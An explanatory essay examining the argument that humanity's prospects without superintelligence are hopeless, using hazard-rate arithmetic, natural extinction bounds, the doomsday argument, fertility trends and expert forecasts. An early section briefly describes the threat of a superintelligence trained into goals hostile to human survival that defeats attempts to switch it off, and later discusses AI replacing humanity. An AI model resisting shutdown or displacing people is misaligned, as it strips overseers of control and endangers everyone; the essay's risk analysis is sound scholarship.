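# Is long-term human survival hopeless, and would that justify risking extinction to build AI?

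## The argument and the claims it depends on

Human extinction means that no humans remain alive, and extinction risk is the probability of that over a stated period, such as the next century. Philosophers use a wider term, existential risk, which also covers any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Asteroids, nuclear war and engineered diseases are the older worries. The newer one is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and many researchers think it could kill everyone.

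The obvious response to such a danger is to slow down or stop. Some people reject that response because they think humanity has no long-term future to protect. As numbered premises, their reasoning runs:

1. Without superintelligence, humanity's long-term prospects are hopeless.
2. Superintelligence offers a better future.
3. When the alternative is hopeless, a real risk of extinction is acceptable.
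4. So humanity should build superintelligence despite the risk of extinction.

Hardly anyone states all four lines of the argument together. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach comes close in The Inside View's podcast interview *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*. He compares humanity to locusts that have swarmed too fast to last, and concludes that "per default, we are dead". He thinks AI might give people the foresight they lack, or carry life into a new stage beyond human bodies. He also thinks it is possible but not very likely that AI will deliberately wipe out humanity, so he is defending a smaller risk than the numbered argument would allow.

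Two expressions in the premises, "hopeless" and "a better future", can each mean several different things. The argument works only if each expression keeps the same meaning throughout and the two meanings fit together.

### Why AI might cause extinction

Aligned AI is AI that reliably pursues what its makers or humanity intend. Engineers train a modern system and then test how it behaves, rather than writing its goals line by line. The worry is that a superintelligence could come out of training with goals incompatible with human survival, and that it could be so much more capable than its makers that it defeats any attempt to switch it off, leaving them no chance to try again. People could also use powerful AI to kill on a vast scale, for example with new pathogens.

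The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the bleakest well-known statement of this case. Many experts put the chance of extinction closer to 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In 2023 a large group of leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Many of them were independent of the industry, which is one reason *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes the warning seriously.

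Others think the danger is overstated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into chains of premises. Of 209 conclusions about extinction, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The pessimists mostly described humans losing control of AI. Optimists such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expected capability to arrive gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts, and only 11% were about values. Podcast guests are an odd sample, but LeCun and his pessimistic counterpart in the study's main example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, both treated extinction as unacceptable, an assumption that premise 3 puts in doubt. Better evidence about the technology could therefore settle much of the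 usual dispute over AI risk without settling the dispute over premise 3.

### Four meanings of "hopeless"

A person who calls humanity's prospects hopeless may mean any of these:

- Extinction is likely soon, within a century or a few.
- Extinction is certain eventually, though perhaps not for millions of years.
- Humans will change beyond recognition, or something else will replace them, whatever anyone does about AI.
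- Every person now alive will die.

It is easy to move from one of these claims to another without noticing. Bach says "dead by default" first of the species and later of the individual, whose body will fail at about eighty. His interviewer granted that the risks from asteroids and nuclear war add up over millions of years, but objected that it is a much bigger claim that everyone will die within a century or two from something other than AI. Bach answered that he meant the end of a prosperous technological civilisation, not necessarily full extinction, and declined to give a number.

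How soon extinction is likely to come depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of extinction in a given year or century if humanity has survived until then. If the hazard is a constant *r* per century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and the expected survival time is 1/*r* centuries, counting the century in which extinction comes.

| Constant hazard per century | Expected survival | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 100 centuries |
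|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 99% | 90% |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 90% | 37% |
| 20% | 5 centuries | 11% | about 2 in 10 billion |

All three rows end in extinction. The same is true if the hazard varies but never falls below some floor *f*, however small. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then at most (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so extinction is certain in the long run. This holds even for a floor of one in a million per century, though the expected wait could be as long as a hundred million years.

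Humanity can last forever only if the extinction hazard per century falls fast enough for its sum over all future centuries to be finite. If the hazard is 10% this century and halves every century after that, the sum is 20%, and humanity has about an 81% chance of never going extinct. If the hazard is instead 10% divided by the number of the century (10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on), it also falls towards zero, but the sum grows without limit and extinction is certain.

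Many people who study existential risk place a more modest hope in the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad specifies fewer than 50 centuries of elevated risk, followed by a risk of less than 1% per century. At 1% per century, the low-risk period would last only about 100 centuries on average, so a very long future requires a risk far below 1%.

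If extinction is likely soon, there is a strong case for accepting some risk from AI, provided that AI would remove more danger than it adds. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reasons in roughly this way. Even before counting AI, he put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, from nuclear war, climate change or ecological collapse. He thought AI about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it, and favoured proceeding with "extreme caution". The same reasoning favours anything else that makes nuclear war less likely, and each success weakens the case for accepting the risk from AI.

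The best-known high estimates also fall short of hopelessness. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and a median estimate of 19% for extinction by 2100 among participants at a 2008 Oxford conference. Both figures imply a chance of more than 80% that humanity reaches 2100 without such a catastrophe. Both also include the risk from AI, so the risk without AI is lower.

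That danger can also change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that once any risky technology exists, further development can reduce risk, because it speeds up technical remedies and makes societies rich enough to pay for safety. If they are right, stagnation is not safe, but other kinds of progress might provide some of the protection attributed to superintelligence in premise 2.

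Suppose instead that humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction each century, so that extinction is eventually certain. This is a reason to build a protective superintelligence at some point, but a poor reason to hurry. If a century of research cut the risk that building it causes extinction from 10% to 5%, waiting would raise humanity's chance of surviving from 90% to about 94% (0.99 × 0.95). A civilisation with superintelligence may also face some hazard that never falls to zero. If certain extinction were enough to make a future hopeless, the future with AI could be hopeless too, and we would have no reason to prefer it. The comparison therefore has to be about how long each future lasts and how good it is.

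Bach's example of change beyond recognition is that people who edit their genomes to live on Mars may have children who do not look much like us. If such change is coming anyway, a future is not lost merely because its inhabitants differ from present humans. But that conclusion is about what to value, and it does not justify risking people's lives, since a species can change in this way for millions of years while its members live out their lives and raise their children.

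Another argument starts from the claim that everyone now alive will die. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker writes that extinction is only "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen", and that the one plausible way to prevent those deaths is AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can). The philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody builds it. At most, this argument shows that a person may reasonably risk an earlier death for a chance of a far longer life. That reason for building AI hardly depends on the fate of the species. It would be just as strong if humanity were sure to last a billion years without AI, and it would mostly vanish if AI could protect the species for ever but do nothing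 about ageing. Calling extinction a "shuffling up" of deaths also obscures how much life some people would lose, since extinction next year would take some seventy years from a newborn and very few from someone of ninety.

### Protector or successor

Some people picture the better future as one in which AI protects and enriches humans by curing diseases, helping to prevent wars and defending against new weapons. Others hold a view called successionism, that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the training method called reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

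Both hopes appear in the chains of reasoning that Koçak and colleagues extracted in the podcast study. In six chains, advanced AI solves threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. In four others, machines carry life and the human legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans die. The researchers classified all ten as optimistic. They classified another seven, in which AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species, as pessimistic, although much the same thing happens in them as in the group of four.

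How bad human extinction would be depends on which of these futures is the goal. Extinction would mean the whole plan had failed if AI is meant to protect humanity, but it may be part of the plan's success if AI is meant to be humanity's successor. In the successor case, the outcome to fear is a universe of machines with nothing of value in it. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this concern in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's companion site. They argue that a superintelligence that people build in haste might not be conscious and would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds.

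The hope placed in AI also has to answer the specific reason for despair. If the reason is that everyone now alive will die, the AI has to be a protector, because a successor that kills those people only makes them die sooner. A successor could be enough if the reason is that something else will replace humans anyway, but then proponents can no longer promise longer lives to people now alive. The argument fails if it combines the despair from one case with the hope from the other.

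### How much risk is acceptable

Premise 3 is a step from "hopeless" to "acceptable", and the usual tool for such steps is expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed. Let *V*₀ be the value of the future without superintelligence, *V*₁ the value of a successful future with it, and zero the value of extinction. Let *p* be the probability that building superintelligence causes extinction. Building then has the higher expected value when (1 − *p*)*V*₁ > *V*₀, which is to say when

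*p* < 1 − *V*₀/*V*₁.

If the future without AI is worth nine-tenths as much as the future with it, any risk below 10% is acceptable. If it is worth half as much, the limit is 50%. If "hopeless" means worthless, *V*₀ is zero and any risk short of certainty is acceptable. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how bad the future without AI would be, and using "hopeless" loosely can turn an argument for taking a small risk into one for taking almost any risk.

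Some people do not accept this rule for a bet that could kill everyone. Aaronson coined the term Faust parameter for the highest probability of catastrophe that a person would accept from AI. His own "might be as high as 0.02" for an existential catastrophe, in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He also forecast a chance of about 2% that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction, and readers confused this forecast with the limit he would accept. Accepting the gamble requires the forecast to be below the limit.

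What goes into *V*₀ and *V*₁ depends on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, an act is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, the value of possible future lives counts even if those people would otherwise never exist. If everyone became infertile tomorrow but lived out a normal lifespan in comfort, humanity would go extinct without anyone dying early. On a person-affecting view, the loss would be limited to what the living suffered from having no successors, whereas on an impersonal view it would include every later generation. Bostrom notes that individual mortality stands out on the first view and existential risk on the second. Decker's reason for building AI is strong on a person-affecting view but weak on an impersonal one, because the mortality of the present generation does little to justify endangering all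 the others.

Background risk is the extinction risk humanity faces if it does not build superintelligence, and it accumulates for as long as humanity waits. Transition risk is the one-off risk of catastrophe when superintelligence is built or deployed. A 10% transition risk equals the background risk accumulated over about 1,050 years at 1% per century, or about 47 years at 20% per century. Taking the transition risk can improve humanity's odds only if success then cuts the background risk for a long time.

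The alternative to building superintelligence now could be building it later. The treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would postpone it, possibly for decades, until adequate safeguards exist. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write on If Anyone Builds It that humanity should build it someday. Over a thirty-year delay, the background risk is about 0.3% if the hazard is 1% per century, and about 6.5% if it is 20% per century. The case for such a delay depends on the danger during those thirty years and on how much safer the wait would make the transition, so pessimism about the next million years is irrelevant to it. Many people now alive would die during the wait, which counts heavily against delay on a person-affecting view.

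## What past survival suggests about how long humanity may last

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. Some people infer from this that natural causes are unlikely to drive humanity extinct in any given century. Others make the doomsday argument, concluding from the same history that far fewer people will probably be born in the future than an optimist would expect.

### The natural extinction rate

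*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the time humans have already survived to estimate how high the rate of extinction from natural causes could be. Researchers cannot measure this rate directly, because *Homo sapiens* has not gone extinct. Survival time reflects all natural hazards, including undiscovered ones, which would be left out if researchers only added up the risks from known hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

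Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant chance, *μ*, of human extinction from natural causes each year. The chance of surviving *t* years is then e^(−*μt*). Humans have survived for about 200,000 years. If *μ* were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting that long would be e⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 500 million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 14,000 the chance is about one in a million, and at 1 in 87,000 it is 10%. The researchers are therefore nearly certain that the natural rate is below 1 in 14,000 a year (about 0.7% per century), and modestly confident that it is below 1 in 87,000 (about 0.1% per century).

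The limits tighten if the human record starts earlier:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly rate probably below | Yearly rate almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
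| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The figures for the genus, in the last row, describe a slightly different risk from the others. Several human species came and went during those two million years, so the row gives a limit on the rate at which the whole human line ends. That is the relevant rate for someone who would not count a future of much-altered descendants as extinction.

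All these figures are upper bounds, and the real rate could be far lower. Even at the upper bounds from the 200,000-year record, a thirty-year delay in building superintelligence would expose humanity to a 0.03% to 0.2% risk of natural extinction, so anyone who argues that humanity must hurry has to point to a different danger.

### Survivorship bias

Humanity's past survival may be weak evidence that its extinction risk is low, because any species that lasts long enough to develop science will find that it survived, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this matters by adding a second event to their model, the moment when humans become able to study their own past. They then recalculate the likelihood of each extinction rate given that this moment came before extinction.

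In the simplest version, the ability to do science arrives by chance at a constant rate. Even if that rate is so low that the average wait would be billions of years, the limits on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two. The modest-confidence limit goes from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The limits rise so little because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that develop science do so early. If extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science after a million, the species that develop science will on average have done so after about 1,000 years. Their record of survival would be much shorter than ours.

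The bias becomes severe only if science cannot develop early. If it always takes exactly 200,000 years, every species that develops science will have survived that long, whatever its yearly risk of extinction, so the record can't be used to estimate the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million, and anyone using this argument to defend that risk would have to believe that developing science unusually early is even less likely. They also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This only suggests that the timing of science could have varied, because making art requires far less knowledge than dating fossils.

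Other species offer a better check, because we could count their extinctions whether these were frequent or rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite typical mammalian rates of up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Our own ancestors probably caused some of these extinctions, and some fossil species "end" only because their descendants look different enough to get a new name. Even so, all these lifespans are well within the limits.

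Most natural catastrophes that could threaten human survival are rare. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once in six million years, and the vast lava floods associated with mass extinctions come every 20 to 30 million. Large volcanic eruptions are more frequent, occurring every 17,000 years by one estimate. But human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

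### The doomsday argument

*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, starts from the same 200,000 years and adds the assumption that we are observing our species at a random point in its history. Under that assumption, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of that history. At the start of this middle stretch, 1/40 of the history has passed, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end, the future is 1/39 as long. *Homo sapiens* would therefore have a 95% chance of lasting between about 5,100 more years (200,000 ÷ 39) and 7.8 million more years (200,000 × 39).

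Gott has also tested the rule on plays, musicals and world leaders. On the day the 1993 paper came out, 44 plays and musicals were running in New York. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports that 40 had since closed, all within their predicted intervals. By then, the rule's predictions for the 313 world leaders in power on the same day had proved right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. Predictions this wide are easy to get right, since the top of each interval is 1,521 times the bottom.

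The rule also ignores everything else we know. Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* gives the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight and so should not expect it to last for centuries. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, adds that long-lasting things are more likely to be around when someone comes to look, which offsets the inference from their present age. Olum also tested Gott's rule on twenty years of Broadway shows and found that it did well for long-running shows and badly for new ones. Under the rule, a show that has run for four days has a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, but only 78% of such shows did.

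Gott's result implies a low risk of extinction in the near future. Under his rule, the chance of the species lasting at least *N* years in total is 200,000/*N*, which makes the chance of extinction in the next century about 0.05%. That is compatible with the limits Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found. The methods differ over the very long run, because a low natural hazard sets no upper limit on how long humanity could last if it reduced its hazards further, while Gott's rule leaves only a 2.5% chance of surviving beyond another 7.8 million years.

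The alarming estimates come from counting births instead of years. Because the population has grown so much, a randomly chosen human is likely to live late in the history of the species. About 60 billion humans have been born, and the same rule gives a 95% interval of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion future births. Bostrom applies this rule to a stable population of 12 billion people who live to 80, which would have 150 million births a year. Humanity would then have a 50% chance of ending within 400 years and a 75% chance of ending within 1,200 years.

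### A version with two hypotheses

The philosopher John Leslie, following an idea of the physicist Brandon Carter, made the argument sounder by starting from what we already believe. Bostrom illustrates it with two hypotheses, that 200 billion humans will ever be born (H₁) and that 200 trillion will (H₂). Suppose you give H₁ a probability of 5% and H₂ 95%, based on the ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and so on.

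Now take into account that you are roughly the 60-billionth human. The argument relies on the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers in some reference class, here all humans who will ever live. If H₁ is true, your chance of having any particular birth rank is 1 in 200 billion. If H₂ is true, it is 1 in 200 trillion, a thousand times smaller. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of H₁ becomes

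(0.05 × 1,000) ÷ (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95) ≈ 0.98.

The argument raises the probability of the smaller total from 5% to 98%. Leslie stresses that the result depends on the starting probability, so someone who first gave H₁ a one-in-a-million chance would still give it only about 0.1%. Leslie also saw the argument as a reason for caution, since people can still reduce the dangers that make H₁ plausible.

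A small total doesn't have to mean an early catastrophe, either. H₁ leaves room for 140 billion more people, enough for more than 900 years at 150 million births a year. If people lived much longer or had far fewer children, the same number of births could be spread over millions of years.

### The choice of reference class

The doomsday argument's result depends on which group of observers you rank yourself among. Bostrom imagines that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will exist until humanity ends. You could rank yourself among all humans or only among those people. You come much earlier in the smaller group, so the two rankings give different probabilities that humanity ends before 2100. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, considers this dependence on the choice of group the argument's biggest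 problem. If the group excludes descendants with computers in their brains, the argument may not reduce the chance that they colonise the galaxy.

Defenders reply that different reference classes answer different questions. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) compares this to ranking people by latitude of birth. My position among Scots, Britons or Europeans can help me estimate the size of that group, and the estimates do not conflict. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) develop a similar reply mathematically in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. If I treat myself as a random member of the genus *Homo*, I learn something about the total size of the genus and the share of it that is *Homo sapiens*. They conclude that the choice of class does not change any substantive result, provided the class is at least as large as the group in question.

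This works well for groups of different sizes that each have their own future. It is less clear how it helps in Bostrom's example, where both groups end on the same day and only the date is unknown. Brewer and colleagues also accept some odd consequences, such as that the last human alive after a calamity should count being last as evidence that the past population was small. They defend this by noting that any sound statistical method will mislead the few people who receive unusual data.

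### The self-indication assumption

Another reply is that your birth rank is only half the evidence. The self-indication assumption holds that your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers, since these contain more chances for you to exist. In the two-hypothesis example, H₂ has a thousand times as many people as H₁, so your existence multiplies the odds of H₂ by 1,000, and your early birth rank then divides them by 1,000. The probability of H₁ returns to its original 5%.

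Olum defends this with an imaginary coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. A doomsday reasoner puts the probability of heads at 99%. Olum says it should stay at 50%, because you were more likely to exist if the coin landed tails. If an experimenter had picked subjects at random from a large waiting pool, everyone would agree that being picked was evidence for the larger experiment. Denying the same of God's coin toss would mean supposing that God was bound to create you in particular.

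The self-indication assumption also has an awkward consequence. If two theories of the universe are otherwise equally plausible, but one implies a trillion times as many observers, the assumption makes that theory a trillion times more likely. Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" therefore tells physicists not to bother with an experiment to decide between them. Olum accepts that the philosopher may be right, but suggests that theories might deserve less initial belief the larger the universe they propose.

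Rejecting the self-indication assumption also has awkward consequences. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) uses a story of Bostrom's in which Adam and Eve, the only two humans, know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. They firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. By doomsday reasoning, they are very unlikely to be the first two of billions of people, so Adam can confidently expect a deer. The paper treats this as absurd and argues that only the self-indication assumption avoids it.

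Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument fails, and that a person's choice of reference class is unavoidably partly subjective. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen agrees that the original argument can be rejected but offers a replacement, which starts from how influential the present generation seems to be rather than from how early we were born. The Global Priorities Institute's summary explains that such influence would be less surprising if humanity ended soon. Mogensen's version relies on further assumptions about the present age, so it is not an inference from past survival alone.

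The doomsday argument only weakly supports the claim that extinction is likely soon, because experts disagree about such basic principles. Its answer changes from 5% to 98% depending on whether one's own existence counts as evidence, so I would not risk anyone's life on it.

### Whether AI minds count

The estimate also depends on whether the reference class includes AI minds. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that if machine intelligences often outlast the civilisations that made them, a randomly chosen observer might be more likely to be artificial than biological, which would make it surprising that we are human.

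Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, uses this oddity to argue that superintelligence will probably never exist. To explain why we are humans rather than mice, even though animals far outnumber people, Pereira weights each mind by how much consciousness it has. Pereira then reasons that if we create one conscious superintelligence, many will follow, and together they will account for most of the experience there ever is. A human mind would then be a very untypical sample, so Pereira concludes that this future is unlikely. The argument has all the weaknesses of the original and also needs a way to measure amounts of consciousness. It does not apply to a superintelligence that is not conscious.

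A comment under the forum post *The anthropic principle tells us that AGI will not be* describes two possible universes in which 10¹¹ humans live and then build an AI that kills them. In one universe the AI is conscious and multiplies into 10⁵⁰ minds, and in the other it is not conscious. A human who uses doomsday reasoning will be almost certain that the AI is not conscious, with odds of about 10³⁹ to 1. Someone who uses the self-indication assumption will consider the two universes equally likely.

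These puzzles matter to anyone who uses the doomsday argument to support premise 1, that humanity's prospects without superintelligence are hopeless. If conscious AI minds count as observers, the argument makes a galaxy full of them less probable, just as it does a galaxy full of humans, so the future promised in premise 2 also looks unlikely. The forum post *Will an AGI ASI adopt the doomsday argument* adds that if AI minds are counted alongside humans and their number keeps doubling, the argument predicts an end within a few doublings.

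If AI minds do not count, a small number of future humans is compatible with AI taking our place. But if they do not count because they are not conscious, their future may be the empty one that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about. A successionist would need AI minds that are conscious enough to be worth having but too unlike ours to count, and an independent reason to draw the line there. A small number of future humans is easier to reconcile with an AI that protects us, at least if the argument counts births, because the AI could keep a stable population alive for thousands of years with very few births.

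### Why natural survival cannot settle new risks

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their result to hazards that have stayed constant or declined over human history. That excludes nuclear weapons, which have existed only since 1945. Applying the same formula to the roughly 80 years we have survived alongside them gives a modest-confidence limit of about 2.8% a year on the extinction rate. At that rate, humanity would have a 6% chance of surviving another century. I don't think the rate is anywhere near that high, but 80 years is too short a record to rule it out, and we have no record for superintelligence.

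Snyder-Beattie and colleagues roughly illustrate how much larger the new risks could be. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. If we suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, even the lower figure gives an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 that year. That is more than four times their near-certain upper limit on the yearly risk from all natural hazards combined. Technology can also worsen old hazards, as when air travel spreads a disease that would once have stayed local, though medicine and food storage may have made some of them less dangerous.

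*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 is 5%, with about three points of that from AI. If the forecast is right, the other two points are still more than twenty times the modest-confidence upper limit on the risk of natural extinction over the same period. A serious case for despair about the next few centuries therefore has to rest on the dangers of human technology.

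The doomsday argument is supposed to cover these dangers too, because it makes no assumption about what causes extinction. Olum replies that what matters is that we now have the means to destroy ourselves and lack good safeguards, and that it hardly matters how many people lived before we acquired those means. Olum thinks it sensible to expect either an early end or, if we avoid that and spread through the galaxy, a very long future. The long future would require hazard rates to fall, and we can't learn whether they will from fossils or birth ranks.

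### Falling birth rates

Some pessimists expect humanity to dwindle without any catastrophe. The United Nations estimates that women had about five children on average in the 1960s and now have a little over two. More than half of all countries are below the replacement rate, which is roughly 2.1 children per woman where few children die young.

If the whole world settled at 1.5 children per woman and stayed there, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before (1.5 ÷ 2.1). Starting from 8 billion people and taking 30 years as a generation, the population would fall to 1 billion in about 190 years, to 10 million in about 600, and to the last person in about 2,000. Starting from today's 130 million or so births a year, only about 14 billion more people would be born. The total number of humans ever born would then be small, as the doomsday argument implies is likely, without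 any disaster.

This extrapolation extends a decline of about sixty years over two thousand years. It also applies the same birth rate to everyone. Suppose 1% of people belong to communities that average three children, and their descendants do the same. Those communities grow by 43% each generation while everyone else shrinks by 29%. After about 200 years, the two groups are roughly equal in size, and world population stops falling at around 1.7 billion and starts to grow again. Many children do leave such communities, so neither this scenario nor the decline to zero is a forecast. But the example shows that an average below replacement leads to extinction only if almost every group stays below replacement.

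A smaller population would change the conditions that produced low fertility. Housing and land might become cheaper, governments might pay far more for childcare, and new medical techniques could let people have children later in life. We don't know whether any of this would be enough. An ageing society may suffer serious economic trouble long before its survival is in doubt. That might be a reason to want capable AI, but it would hardly justify risking everyone's life. People would have several generations to try other remedies.

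### Physical limits

The Sun is slowly growing brighter. In roughly a billion years, and perhaps several hundred million years sooner, Earth will probably be unable to support complex life because it will be too hot or have too little carbon dioxide for plants. The Sun will begin to swell into a red giant about five billion years from now. A billion years is 5,000 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. A species with a constant 1 in 870,000 chance of extinction each year would have practically no chance of lasting that long, so the end of Earth's habitability matters only if humanity first reduces its extinction risk far below the natural level.

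AI might outlast that date, since it could run without air, water or mild weather. Humans might too, if they learn to live elsewhere or find a way to shade the planet. AI might make both easier, but a civilisation with hundreds of millions of years to prepare would not need to build it in a hurry.

The far future of the universe is a harder limit. Stars will eventually stop forming, and the smallest, which last longest, will burn out after trillions of years. The accelerating expansion of space is also carrying most other galaxies permanently out of reach, which leaves any civilisation with a finite stock of matter and energy. After the stars are gone, black holes could supply a little energy for vastly longer, until they too evaporate.

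These limits also apply to machines, which need energy to compute and somewhere colder to shed their heat. An AI could stretch its energy supply by running slowly or lying dormant while the universe cools, and might far outlast any biological creature. But if current physics is right, the accelerating expansion of the universe keeps the temperature of space from falling to absolute zero, and the AI would eventually run out of usable energy.

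## Expert forecasts of extinction with and without AI

The fossil record can't tell us how likely nuclear war, engineered viruses or superintelligence are to cause human extinction, so researchers have asked people to estimate the risk. Premise 1 is about humanity's prospects without superintelligence, so the estimates used to support it must exclude the risk from AI. Arguments for despair often cite the total instead. If half the extinction risk this century comes from AI, that half is a reason not to build superintelligence.

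### Forecasts that cover every cause

The figure of 19% for extinction by 2100 comes from an informal questionnaire given to people at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists the median answer for each danger. Superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) were highest, at 5% each. The median was 4% for all wars together, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic and 0.05% for the worst natural one. Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the numbers with caution, partly because they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. People who go to a conference on catastrophe are also likely to be more worried than most.

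Ord's figure of 1 in 6 comes from his 2020 book *The Precipice*. It is one person's judgement after years of research, and it covers every kind of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, not only extinction. Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. He adds another 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers from human activity, and 1 in 50 for a group of five others, including nanotechnology. He puts nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each. Ord assumes that humanity will make serious efforts to reduce these risks, and thinks the total would be about twice as high without those efforts.

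Ord warns that each number could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and other estimates support this view. Fodor's (2020) critical review of the book challenges its claim that this century is exceptionally dangerous. Fodor's estimate for AI was 0.0005%, 20,000 times lower than Ord's.

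The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was the largest attempt to improve on questionnaires. It brought together 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurately predicting events a year or two ahead. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. Because forecasters can't be rewarded after human extinction for having predicted it, the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments and accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts.

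The median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For extinction caused by AI, Hadshar reports medians from the same forecasts of 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Both groups counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument hardly changed either group's forecasts.

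These forecasts are four years old, and participants made them just before the release of ChatGPT. The Institute asked a few participants again in May 2023 and found that most had not changed their minds. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a more recent Metaculus forecast, from March 2026, but that forecast comes from a self-selected online crowd.

### The risk that remains without AI

| Forecast | Period | All causes | AI | Without AI |
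|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | To 2100 | 19% | 5% | About 15% |
| Ord, 2020 (existential catastrophe) | 100 years | 17% | 10% | About 7% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | To 2100 | 6% | 3% | About 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | To 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | About 0.6% |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | To 2100 | 5% | 3% | About 2% |

The last column shows the background risk, which is 1 minus the result of dividing the chance of surviving everything by the chance of surviving AI. Ord's figures give 0.833 ÷ 0.9 = 0.926, so the background risk is 7.4%. The results are rough because the method treats the dangers as independent and the medians as if one person had given them all. The experts' row is especially rough because its total comes from all the experts and its AI figure only from those who specialise in AI.

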